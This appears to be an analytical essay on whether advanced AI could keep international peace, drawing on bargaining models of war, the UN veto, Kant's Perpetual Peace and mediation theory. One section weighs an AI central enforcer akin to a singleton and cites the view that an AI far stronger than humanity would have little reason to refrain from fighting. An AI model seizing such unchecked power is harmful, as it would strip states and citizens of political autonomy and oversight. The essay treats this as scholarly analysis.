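# Whether advanced AI could stabilise or enforce international peace

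## Why states fight, and what a guarantor of peace would have to change

States make agreements about borders, weapons and trade, but no higher authority can make them keep those agreements. Political scientists call this condition international anarchy. The term refers to the lack of an enforcer rather than to disorder, and most pairs of states are at peace in any given year. For centuries people have looked for a guarantor, a third party that would make states keep the peace they have promised, and the latest proposal is that advanced artificial intelligence could stabilise or enforce that peace. Some earlier thinkers wanted a world government, while Immanuel Kant, in 1795, preferred a federation of free states. In the twentieth century, states created the League of Nations and then the United Nations.

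The powers a guarantor of peace would need depend on why states fight. If sensible governments fight because they cannot rely on each other's promises, a guarantor would need quite different powers than if wars came only from malice or only from confusion. Political science has a fairly precise account of how unreliable promises can lead to war, and it can be used to put numbers on what a guarantor would have to achieve.

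### Anarchy and the security dilemma

A state without a protector arms itself. The tanks and missiles that make it safer usually make its neighbour less safe, whatever the state intends, so the neighbour arms too, and the first state ends up facing the danger it armed against. This is called the security dilemma. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes it worse because a government has no way to bind itself to use its weapons only in defence. If it could, its neighbours could ignore the build-up.

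Many scholars thought the lack of an authority above states was enough to explain war. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". The political scientist James Fearon quotes this line in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and argues that it is an incomplete explanation. War harms both sides, whoever wins. The lack of an authority to prevent war explains why it is possible, but not why two governments that both know this don't settle beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would give them.

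### Collective security and the veto

On paper, the United Nations Charter already provides a guarantor of peace through a system of collective security, in which all members undertake to act together against any state that breaks the peace. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. Articles 24 and 25 give the fifteen-member Security Council the main responsibility for peace and oblige all members to carry out its decisions. Chapter VII sets out the Council's enforcement powers. The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of it or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if it thinks these inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces (Article 42). The soldiers belong to the members,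 which promise in Article 43 to make them available under special agreements that each must ratify at home.

The weak point is the Security Council's voting rule. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision of substance needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can stop a decision by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under one provision on regional settlement. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself or any state it wants to protect.

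Recent Security Council votes illustrate the result. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the work of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, which eleven of the fifteen members supported, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bound every state; Russia and China hold that they lapsed in October 2025. The Council therefore disagreed about which obligations existed as well as who should monitor them. Vetoes have also blocked resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and resolutions to end the war that American and Israeli strikes on Iran set off in February 2026, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) recounts. The United States, a belligerent in that war, holds a permanent seat. On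 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a draft about Western Sahara, and Newsroom America's *UK Condemns Russia's Veto of UN Western Sahara Resolution* (2026) describes that vote from the British side. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which secures an explanation but does not override the veto.

Abolishing the Security Council veto would solve only part of the problem. Without it, the Council could lawfully order force against a nuclear-armed great power, but the only forces it could send would be those of other great powers and their allies. Carrying out the order would mean the kind of war that the Charter exists to prevent. The system lacks both a better voting rule and a means of coercion so superior that using it against the strongest state would not amount to a world war. Much of the attraction of an AI enforcer is that it might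 supply such a means.

### War as a failed bargain

Fearon answers his puzzle with what has become the standard bargaining model of war. Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If neither state is risk-seeking, A does better from any peaceful settlement that gives it more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B does better from any that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between those two limits, and its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. So as long as fighting costs anything, there are deals that both sides prefer to war.

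In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

This result holds even if one side is much stronger. A strong state gets a larger share in negotiations because it would win a larger share by fighting, and both sides still avoid the losses of war. The result also holds if a government expects to gain from a war on balance, because it would gain more by receiving the same terms without one. Fearon therefore thinks any explanation of war between rational states must show what stops them from finding a deal in the range, or from keeping it.

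### Hidden strength and the motive to bluff

Governments know things about their own armies and resolve that their rivals do not. If both players in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. The bargaining range still exists, because they cannot both be right, but neither player can see it.

Ignorance alone does not explain much about why states fight, because they can tell each other what they know. Fearon argues that a state seeking good terms has reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, so its rival has reason to discount its claims. His main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russian leadership was almost sure it would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses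 in the Far East and knew how much its own army had improved in a decade of reform. Japan would probably have compromised if Russia had. But simply announcing that its army was better than it looked would not have convinced the Russian leadership, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Some states fight to change what others believe about them. A small nation may resist a large one in a losing war to show others that it is hard to subdue, and a power that others think is in decline may fight to prove them wrong. These states go to war because nobody would believe the same message if they sent it in a less destructive way.

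Hidden information explains less of war than the theorists of the 1990s supposed, according to Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Rivals learn about each other by fighting, so a war that began in ignorance ought to end fairly soon. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The theory also fits the approach to the Second World War badly. In the mid-1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and tried concessions. It went to war in 1939, after it had become more confident about his aims and concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. If hidden information were the only problem, Britain's growing certainty should have led to a settlement, but it brought war nearer. If Powell is right, a guarantor that only gave both sides perfect information would fail to prevent or end some of the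 worst wars.

### Promises that one side will later want to break

The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. They could leave each other alone if there were an effective sheriff, but without one neither can credibly promise to. The usual remedy for distrust, cooperating as long as the other side does and retaliating when it stops, does not work here because the victim of the first breach may not survive to retaliate.

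Military technology can put states in the same position. Suppose A is more likely to win if it strikes first than if B does. Once the difference between those two probabilities exceeds the combined costs of war, no division of the prize will keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has occurred often, and notes that the governments of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons, despite their faith in the offensive. He thinks a first-strike advantage is dangerous because it narrows the range of deals that would hold, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

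He thinks preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can, is more common. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize in every period that remains, and each side loses 0.1 once from the fighting. A would win with probability 0.6 in the first period, but only 0.3 from the second period on, because B has grown stronger.

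| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War in period 1 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3 | 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 |
| War in period 2, counting periods 2 to 4 | 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 |
| Best peace for A without a binding promise | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0 + 2.2 = 2.2 |
| Binding 60:40 split, all four periods | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| The same split, counting periods 2 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

In the first period, B can give A at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. After that B is strong and will concede only the 0.8 that A could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to A, while war now is worth 2.3, so A attacks. Powell sets a more generous limit by supposing that B, once strong, takes no more than its own war value of 2.0 and leaves A the other 1.0. That raises the most A can get from peace to 2.0, which is still less than the 2.3 from war.

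A binding 60:40 split would give A 2.4 and B 1.6, which is 0.1 more each than they get from the war. Any binding split that gave A between 57.5 and 62.5 per cent would leave both better off than fighting. B would gladly promise the 60:40 split. But from the second period on, that split would give B only 1.2, while a war would give it 2.0, so B would gain 0.8 by breaking its promise. A can calculate this too. The war happens even though neither side has lied, miscalculated or become greedier.

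The two states could avoid war if the change were slower. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, its war value from the second period on would be 1.4, and B could keep the peace by letting A have the first prize, which would bring A's total to 2.4. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the rising state's war value grows from one period to the next by more than war would destroy. In the four-period example, B's war value rises by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2.0, while the war destroys only 0.2. He finds the same mechanism behind first-strike wars and behind quarrels over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938. A state that gives up strategic ground today will be weaker in tomorrow's negotiation. He also describes a different route to war, in which nobody's power shifts. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may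 come to think that one war would cost less than arming indefinitely.

The example also shows roughly what a guarantor would have to do. To keep B to the 60:40 split, it must impose a penalty of more than 0.8 on B for a breach. If it catches or punishes only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 1.6. Alternatively, it could fight on A's side, but it would then have to reduce B's chance of victory from 0.7 to about 0.43. A must also trust the guarantee in advance. A gets 2.4 in all if the guarantee holds, but only 1.4 if it fails (0.6 in the first period and 0.8 afterwards). Since an immediate attack would give A 2.3, A will forgo it only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the guarantee will hold. A deal that gave A the whole of the first prize and the rest of its 2.4 later would reduce the confidence A needs, but only to about 83 per cent. These figures come from one invented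 case, but a guarantor that usually works might be no use to a state that has only one chance to strike.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

A third explanation, which Fearon accepts in principle but doubts in most cases, is that states sometimes fight over things that cannot be divided. For example, only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over who would take it set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually compensate each other with something else or link the dispute to a different one, as rulers did when they bought and sold provinces. Where they cannot, Fearon suspects that the reason is domestic politics, especially nationalism, and seldom the nature of what is disputed.

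Powell goes further and argues that fighting over an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability *p*, the two states could draw lots with the same odds instead, and both would expect to do better because they would save what the fighting destroys. Two firms in a contract dispute go to binding arbitration for the same reason. But the state that loses the draw still has its army and can fight anyway. On Powell's view, a guarantor could therefore settle even a quarrel over a throne or a holy city by making the loser accept the result, without finding a cleverer way to divide the prize.

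### Causes outside the model

The bargaining model assumes that states calculate correctly and act as single decision-makers. Fearon says at the outset that wars can have other causes, and he sets two of them aside. The first is that leaders may be irrational, misjudging the enemy or neglecting the losses war will bring. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom he cites, traced the optimism on both sides before many wars to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". The second is that leaders may act rationally in their own interest, because they enjoy the benefits of victory while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks this second kind of cause is very important in practice.

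Honour and ideology fit this model only in part. The model weighs the losses from war against the value of what is at stake, so a government that cares enormously about a shrine or a border will accept more deaths to win it, and the bargaining range shrinks. But a leader who values the fighting itself, or who sees any compromise with unbelievers as a defeat, may see no losses to avoid by settling, and then there may be no bargaining range at all. *The puzzle of war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists such "unreasonable" preferences as a separate cause of war, alongside private information and commitment problems. That seems correct, because a theory that leaves out these preferences will fail to explain some wars.

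In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is much like explaining why a particular coin came up heads. If so, a guarantor can lower the odds of war, but it will take many crises to tell whether it has.

### Four roles for an AI system

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for systems that match or surpass people over a wide range of intellectual work. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a narrower term, artificial general intelligence, for AI that can substitute for human labour across much of the economy. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Writers who want AI to help keep the peace propose four jobs for it, and only the last clearly requires superintelligence.

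1. As an adviser, the system tells governments what a war would probably cost and who would win it, or looks for terms that both could accept. Its target is misperception and honest miscalculation. It can also reduce the problem of hidden strength, if rivals trust it with their secrets.
2. As a monitor, it checks whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, which is what arms controllers call verification. This attacks private information directly, and the motive to bluff along with it, since a claim that others can check is no longer a bluff. In the four-period example, though, both sides know everything already, and A attacks all the same.
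3. As a binder of promises, it works inside the state that made the promise. Treaty-following AI would carry out its government's orders except where these would breach a designated treaty. The aim is to solve the commitment problem from within, so that B could not break the split even when it wanted to.
4. As an enforcer, it stops or punishes the breach from outside. A central enforcer, a single system with enough force to do this to any state, would end international anarchy altogether, and would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy.

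The causes of war outside the model favour the fourth role, the enforcer. Good advice does not restrain a leader who suffers none of the harm of war, and monitoring does not deter a zealot who doesn't mind being caught. The zealot may also refuse to install a system that binds him to his promises. Only an enforcer is meant to stop him whatever he wants, so the boldest claims about AI and peace rely on one.

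The bargaining model gives little reason to expect restraint from the enforcer itself. Goldstein applies the model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity, but only where the systems are roughly as powerful as humans. When one side is far stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and he compares this to people stepping on anthills. The prospect of losses gives states a reason not to fight each other, but it would give hardly any to an enforcer strong enough to deter every state. The enforcer's restraint would have to come from its design or from whoever controls it.

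## Peace as an ideal and peace as a mechanism: Kant's distinction

Some plans for lasting peace set it as a goal, while others describe a mechanism for achieving it. A goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody ever reaches it, but a state that has disarmed because it trusts a mechanism needs that mechanism to work. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant drew this distinction precisely in his theory of knowledge. He later wrote one of the most influential peace plans in modern philosophy, and readers still disagree about which kind of plan it is.

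### Regulative and constitutive ideas

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes between using an idea constitutively, to describe an object that really exists, and using it regulatively, only as a guide to effort. Someone who uses an idea regulatively does not claim that anything real corresponds to it or that anyone will fully reach it.

Kant takes one of his examples from anatomy, where anatomists assume that every part of an animal's body serves some purpose. If they treat this as a regulative idea, they use it as a rule to keep looking when an organ has no known function. If the organ turns out to have none, their search has failed, but the science is unharmed. Treated as a constitutive idea, the assumption becomes a claim that every organ does have a purpose, which goes well beyond what anyone has observed.

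Kant expects people to confuse the two, and the first error he describes is "lazy reason". He takes the name from an ancient sophism, which says that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. People who mistake a guiding idea for an established fact stop doing the work the idea was meant to guide. A government that thought peace was already assured could make the same mistake.

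In this part of the *Critique*, Kant discusses the ideas of the soul, the world as a whole and God. He extends this way of thinking to peace in his political writings, but the fit is imperfect because acting as if the soul were simple and unchanging cannot make it so, whereas governments that act as if peace were possible may bring some of it about. His readers disagree mainly about how much peace governments could bring about this way.

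### Kant's draft treaty

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) imitates the treaties of its day, with preliminary articles, definitive articles and a secret article. The title comes from a Dutch inn sign that showed a graveyard. Kant counts only an end to all hostilities as peace, and calls anything less a truce.

The six preliminary articles are prohibitions, and three apply at once. States must not sign a peace treaty while secretly reserving grounds for a future war. They must not interfere by force in another state's constitution or government. In war, they must not use methods that would make it impossible to trust them afterwards, such as assassination, poisoning or incitement to treason. Kant allows some delay in applying the other three, because acting too quickly could defeat their purpose. These require states to stop acquiring one another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or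 gift, to eventually abolish standing armies, and not to borrow to pay for their foreign policy.

Kant anticipated the modern theory of war in his argument against standing armies. He argued that an army always ready to march threatens neighbouring states, which enlarge their own armies in response. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and a state attacks to end the expense. In Powell's model, states can go to war for the same reason.

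The three definitive articles describe the peace itself. Every state should be a republic, international law should rest on a federation of free states, and foreigners should have a right to hospitality.

Kant defines a republic as representative government in which one body makes the laws and another carries them out. He expects republics to avoid war because the citizens who must agree to it would also have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who treats the state as his property can declare war without giving up his banquets or hunts. The first problem Kant tries to solve is that such leaders can gain from wars that others suffer, a case Fearon set aside.

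The evidence only partly supports Kant. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006), reports that democracies did not fight one another in the previous two centuries, but were as ready to fight non-democracies as non-democracies were to fight each other. She points out that citizens of a powerful country may expect to gain from attacking a weak one, and that the representatives who vote for a war often come from a different social class than the people who fight it.

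Kant's right to hospitality is narrow. Foreigners may arrive and ask to trade or stay, and nobody may treat them as enemies for doing so. Their hosts may turn them away unless the foreigners would die as a result. Kant wanted distant peoples to have peaceful contact that law could later regulate, and he condemned the European powers for treating a visit as a conquest.

### The league as a substitute

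Kant thinks that people escape lawlessness only by submitting to common, enforceable laws. He argues that rationally, states should do the same, giving up their lawless freedom to form a growing state of states that eventually includes every people on earth. But states do not want this, so in place of a world republic he proposes a "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding league that averts war, though with a constant danger that war will break out again.

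The league would have no power to coerce its members. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant models it on a congress to which states bring their complaints for arbitration. The German writer Friedrich Gentz pointed out in 1800 that states will honour a free treaty only as long as no signatory has both the will and the power to break it. In that case, he wrote, they would have had peace without the treaty.

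This is an early statement of the commitment problem. In the four-period example, Kant's league could recommend the 60:40 split, but it could not penalise B for breaking it later.

In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Kleingeld partly defends leagues of states. A permanent congress gives states a place to negotiate and a neutral party to hear them, including some states that would otherwise have gone to war without looking for either. She thinks critics count the wars that leagues fail to stop and overlook those they prevent, postpone or shorten. These benefits are a good reason to have a league, but a neutral hearing does not solve the commitment problem.

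### The case against a universal monarchy

Kant prefers even a world of separate, hostile states to a universal monarchy, by which he means one power that outgrows the others and absorbs them. He argues that laws lose their force as the territory under one government expands, and that the government turns into a "soulless despotism", which destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. He adds that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world.

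Thorpe (2019), in *Kant on the 'Guarantee of Perpetual Peace'*, traces the claim about territory to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and notes that it was far more plausible when messages travelled slowly. He mentions the United States and India as large, diverse countries that seem fairly stable, though he is not sure they will remain so. Whether machine administration would answer Kant's objections is a separate question, because it concerns the right to govern as well as the ability to do so.

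Better communications do not address the fear of despotism, and might make a despot more effective. Kant distinguishes a peace that lasts because a ruler has drained everyone's energies from one that rests on a balance among vigorous rivals. He would therefore object to a universal monarchy even if it stopped every war.

### What nature guarantees

Kant's First Supplement argues that nature itself guarantees perpetual peace through people's selfish inclinations, whether or not they mean well. This is his answer to why anyone should expect selfish people to achieve the peace that reason requires.

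Kant describes a process for each level of law. Within a country, the threat from its neighbours drives a people to form a state. Even a nation of devils could design a good one if they could reason, by arranging institutions so that their hostile aims cancel out. Between countries, differences of language and religion keep peoples from merging into one empire. These differences also cause hatred and give excuses for war, but Kant expects peoples to move gradually towards agreement on principles as culture grows. Across borders, trade gives everyone a reason to want peace, and governments that depend on money try to mediate wherever war threatens, without any moral motive.

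Kant sees signs of nature's foresight even in the driftwood that reaches people in the treeless Arctic. But he says that we supply this purpose from our own minds rather than observe it in nature, much as an anatomist assumes that an unexplained organ has a function. He also says that nature's guarantee of peace does not entitle anyone to predict that peace will come. It shows only that the goal is not a fantasy, which is enough to make working towards it a duty.

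Thorpe argues that Kant uses "guarantee" to mean that peace is really possible, and that readers who take it as a forecast of history misunderstand Kant. Kant's own refusal to predict peace supports this reading. But if Thorpe is right, no government could rely on the guarantee when deciding whether to disarm.

### Can anyone reach the goal?

In section 61 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant calls perpetual peace an "unachievable idea". He argues that a state of states covering the whole earth would be too large to govern or to protect all its members, and that several smaller ones would be at war with each other again. Yet he also says that we can continually approach perpetual peace and have a duty to do so.

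The National Interest's *Immanuel Kant and the Myth of Perpetual Peace* presents peace as only a regulative idea, quoting Kant's instruction that "we must act as if it is something real, though perhaps it is not". On this reading, people who treat a peaceful federation of democracies as an achievable end mistake a regulative idea for a constitutive one. The essay goes too far when it makes the same claim about republican government, because Kant thought that France had just become a republic and hoped that other states would gather around it.

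Thorpe takes the more hopeful view that Kant saw peace as both a moral ideal and a realistic goal. That goal is a world of independent republics under international law, without a world state. Section 61 is hard to reconcile with this view unless peace among such republics can fall short of perpetual peace and still count as success.

Kleingeld offers a third reading, in which the league is a step towards a federation with coercive powers. She has to explain why Kant would let people force one another into a state but would not let states force one another into a federation. She answers that people without a state have no public law to lose, so on Kant's view even a bad state is an improvement. States already have law inside their borders. If the strongest state compelled the rest to join, it could destroy the rights that citizens of a freer state had won. Even a tyrant's subjects might want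 to be rid of him without wanting to live under the federation's idea of justice. The peoples must therefore choose to join, and Kant once expected the process to take thousands of years. Kleingeld also argues that Kant's attack on universal monarchy concerns an empire that absorbs its neighbours, and does not rule out a federation that its members enter freely.

In *The Kantian Federation*, Caranti agrees that Kant always regarded a world republic or a coercive federation as the only true guarantor of peace. But he doubts that states can pool their sovereignty as easily as many modern writers suppose. A state that hands over control of its armed forces gives up the part of sovereignty that matters most for peace. Caranti finds it unclear how states could do this without violating the rights of citizens who opposed it.

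Of these readings, Kleingeld's explains the most, because it accounts for both the passages in which Kant demands a state of states and those in which he settles for a league. She also accepts that he thought the final goal would remain out of reach, which brings her close to the readers who call peace merely regulative, but on her reading Kant still recommends a definite next step.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

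In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that the international system is moving towards a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, a prediction that Kant declined to make.

His mechanism combines two pressures. Individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and they will fight for that recognition. Meanwhile, rivalry under anarchy makes weapons and wars more destructive, which raises the price of denying it. Wendt thinks these pressures push the world through five stages:

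1. In a system of states, governments do not recognise each other's right to exist.
2. In a society of states, they accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully but have no common defence against a member that turns violent.
4. Under collective security, all of them defend each one, but they can still withdraw their consent.
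5. In a world state, they no longer have that option.

Each stage gives way to the next because it leaves someone's recognition insecure.

Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that this leaves too little room for choice. Wendt was famous for arguing that anarchy is what states make of it, and if that is so, leaders can refuse to take the steps that lead to a world state. Wendt answered that people can choose freely at each point while the system as a whole still tends towards one result. This is logically possible, and populations often behave more predictably than the people in them. But it requires the strong claim that no government or alliance can indefinitely resist the pressures towards a world state, and history cannot establish that claim because no world state has yet existed.

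Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, that does not help a government whose neighbour will be stronger next year. Like State A in the four-period example, that government has to decide now what to do.

### Five questions for a guarantee

A government in A's position needs to know what would happen if its neighbour broke the agreement. The following test comes from none of the authors above and serves here as a working tool. A plan for peace becomes a determinate mechanism when it answers five questions:

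1. Who acts?
2. On what information?
3. By what means?
4. Against whom?
5. What happens when it fails?

Kant's guarantee by nature makes a useful first case, because he explained how it was supposed to work.

Nobody in Kant's account acts as a guarantor of peace. Kant describes nature as an artist with a plan, but also says that people read this plan into it. The real actors are rulers, voters and merchants who pursue their own ends, and none of them has the job of stopping an aggressor.

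The mechanism relies on whatever voters and merchants happen to know about their own interests. Voters need some idea of what they would lose in a war, and merchants need to know what they would lose if trade stopped. No one checks whether states are keeping their agreements. If voters wrongly expect to win with few losses, the mechanism can push them towards war.

Kant is most specific about the means of producing peace, which are the expense of war, the pressure of hostile neighbours and the profits of trade. War itself thus helps produce peace, since it drives people into states and they learn from it how expensive fighting is.

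These pressures are not aimed at any particular state, so an invasion can ruin the country that suffers it while the invader profits. A guarantor would have to put the loss on the state that broke the agreement, which nature cannot do.

When the guarantee fails, there is another war, and Kant expects the survivors to learn from it. He knew that there might be no survivors, and wrote that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only in the graveyard of the human race. He therefore banned the methods of warfare that he thought led to such a war. The ban is a rule for states to follow, but nothing in his guarantee stops a state that ignores it.

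With his guarantee, Kant therefore answers one of the five questions fairly well and the others poorly or not at all. He offered the guarantee as a reason to keep working for peace, so these weaknesses do not refute him. But A could not safely give up its chance to attack unless it was at least 90 per cent sure of a guarantee, and Kant says explicitly that his does not support a prediction.

A plan can also answer the questions and still work badly, but clear answers make its faults easier to pinpoint than those of a plan that gives none. The UN Charter's answers, for example, are clear enough that many of the Security Council's failures can be traced to the veto.

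### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Kant's duty of continual approximation seems to imply that each step towards the ideal is an improvement, but a well-known result in economics gives reason to doubt this. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) shows that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for its best possible state, meeting the others is no longer desirable in general. For example, competition is usually better than monopoly, but if a monopolist's factories pollute a river and nobody can make the firm pay for the damage, breaking up the monopoly may increase both production and pollution.

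A world police force without impartial courts would raise the same problem. A complete legal order has common laws, courts that apply them fairly and police who enforce the courts' judgments. If states created a police force able to defeat any army before they created the courts, whoever commanded the police would decide which side in a dispute was the aggressor.

In the bargaining model, suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and that war would cost each side 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any peaceful settlement will give B between 0.3 and 0.5. Now suppose that A's allies control the new police force and that A is certain to win with its help. War becomes worth 0.9 to A and −0.1 to B. The two states can still settle peacefully, but B will get at most 0.1.

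The police force might be a success if judged by the number of wars, since B has no reason to resist. But B has lost at least 0.2 because A gained control of the police, regardless of who had the better claim to the territory. An impartial court could have used the same force to secure B's fair share. Kant would call the arrangement without the court despotism, his word for a government that both makes and administers the laws, treating the public will as its own.

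Kleingeld discusses a proposal of this kind from the philosopher Thomas Carson. He suggested in 1988 that the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world government with enough force to defeat any national army, and compel the other nations to join. Kleingeld objects that the citizens of the compelled states would lose their political autonomy, even if the founders meant well. She also points out that it is unfair for critics to compare Kant's imperfect league with a perfect world state, because any actual world state would have flaws too.

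Kant warned that fusing states before people had become morally better would do harm. The second-best problem extends that warning to other partial steps. It shows that a step's direction is not enough to justify it, though it does not show that such steps always do harm. Someone has to work out what each step would do while the other conditions are still missing. Kant's league would have arbitration without police, so a strong state could ignore its rulings and a weak state would be about as exposed as before. Police without a court could leave the weak state worse off.

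## AI as adviser and mediator between hostile states

An AI adviser cannot compel governments, so it can prevent a war only if more information would lead them to settle and they believe what it tells them.

### How advice could prevent a war

Two overconfident governments can miss a deal that both would prefer to war. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, and war would do each of them damage worth 0.2. State A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while State B puts A's chance at 0.3. A therefore insists on at least 0.6 (0.8 less 0.2), and B will concede at most 0.5 (0.3 plus 0.2), so no division satisfies both. They can find a deal only if the gap between their estimates is smaller than the combined damage from war, and here the gap is 0.5 while the combined damage is 0.4.

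An AI adviser that both governments trusted could narrow that gap. It would use what is known about forces, supplies and terrain to simulate the war many times, then give each government an estimate of A's chances. Suppose A then lowers its estimate of its chances to 0.7, and B raises its estimate of A's chances to 0.35. A now needs at least 0.5 of the land, and B will concede up to 0.55. These modest corrections make a deal possible, even though the governments still disagree about who would win and may both be wrong. The adviser could then look for terms in that range, such as a 52:48 split, or a package that trades some of the land for water rights.

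Advice could also do harm. If each government has its own system, trained on its own intelligence and tuned to please its own generals, the two governments' estimates may move further apart. And advice does not help with a commitment problem like the one in the four-period example, where both sides already know everything.

### When governments believe a mediator

Governments hide much of what an adviser would need to know, so a third party often has to persuade one side that the other is more determined than it looks. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied mediators who urge one side to concede because the other will fight. Kydd (2003) writes that Argentina would presumably not have started the Falklands crisis if it had known that Britain would fight for the islands.

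In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd argues that neutrality can make a mediator's warning worthless, because a mediator who only wants to avoid war has a reason to give the warning whether or not it is true. This challenges the view, which people often assume, that neutral mediators are the most effective.

In an invented example, A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and are equally likely to win a war over it. War would also inflict losses of 0.1 on A, so fighting is worth 0.4 to A. A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. Either type would accept an even split, but if A demands 0.7, a resolute B will fight and an irresolute B will give in. By demanding 0.7, A expects 0.55 on average (half of 0.7 plus half of 0.4), which is better than the safe 0.5 from an even split. So A makes the demand, and the chance of war is 50 per cent.

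Now suppose a mediator has looked at B more closely and puts the chance that B is resolute at either 90 or 10 per cent. If A believes a report of 90 per cent, it will settle for an even split. If it believes a report of 10 per cent, it will demand 0.7 and run a 10 per cent risk of war. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore report 90 per cent in both cases. A can work this out, so it ignores the report and demands 0.7 as before. If the mediator were honest and A believed it, the overall chance of war would fall from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

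A mediator has a reason to be honest with A only if it also wants A to do well. When the true figure is 10 per cent, telling A the truth gets it 0.17 more on average than the even split, but carries a 10 per cent risk of war. If avoiding war is worth 1 to the mediator, it will tell the truth only if it values A winning the whole territory at more than about 0.59.

If Kydd is right, an AI system built by A's government could credibly advise A to back down, because it would have no motive to favour B. B would have little reason to believe the same system when it urged B to concede, and even less reason to give it the secrets it would need to judge B's resolve. Both governments would discount warnings from a system built by a neutral developer and trained above all to prevent war, just as they would discount those of Kydd's neutral mediator.

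Mediators can also be credible without taking sides. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators have more to lose by lying because a free press is more likely to expose them. Software might earn trust through testing. Before a crisis, both governments could run a system on thousands of invented disputes and check whether it exaggerates, which they cannot do with a human envoy. But they would need to know that the system in use was the one they had tested, and that it would behave the same way in a real dispute.

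### The claim of objectivity

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie made the best-known case for AI advice in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as "immune to fear and favor" and say it offers "a new possibility of objectivity in strategic decision-making". They also want to preserve human subjectivity, which they consider essential to the responsible use of force.

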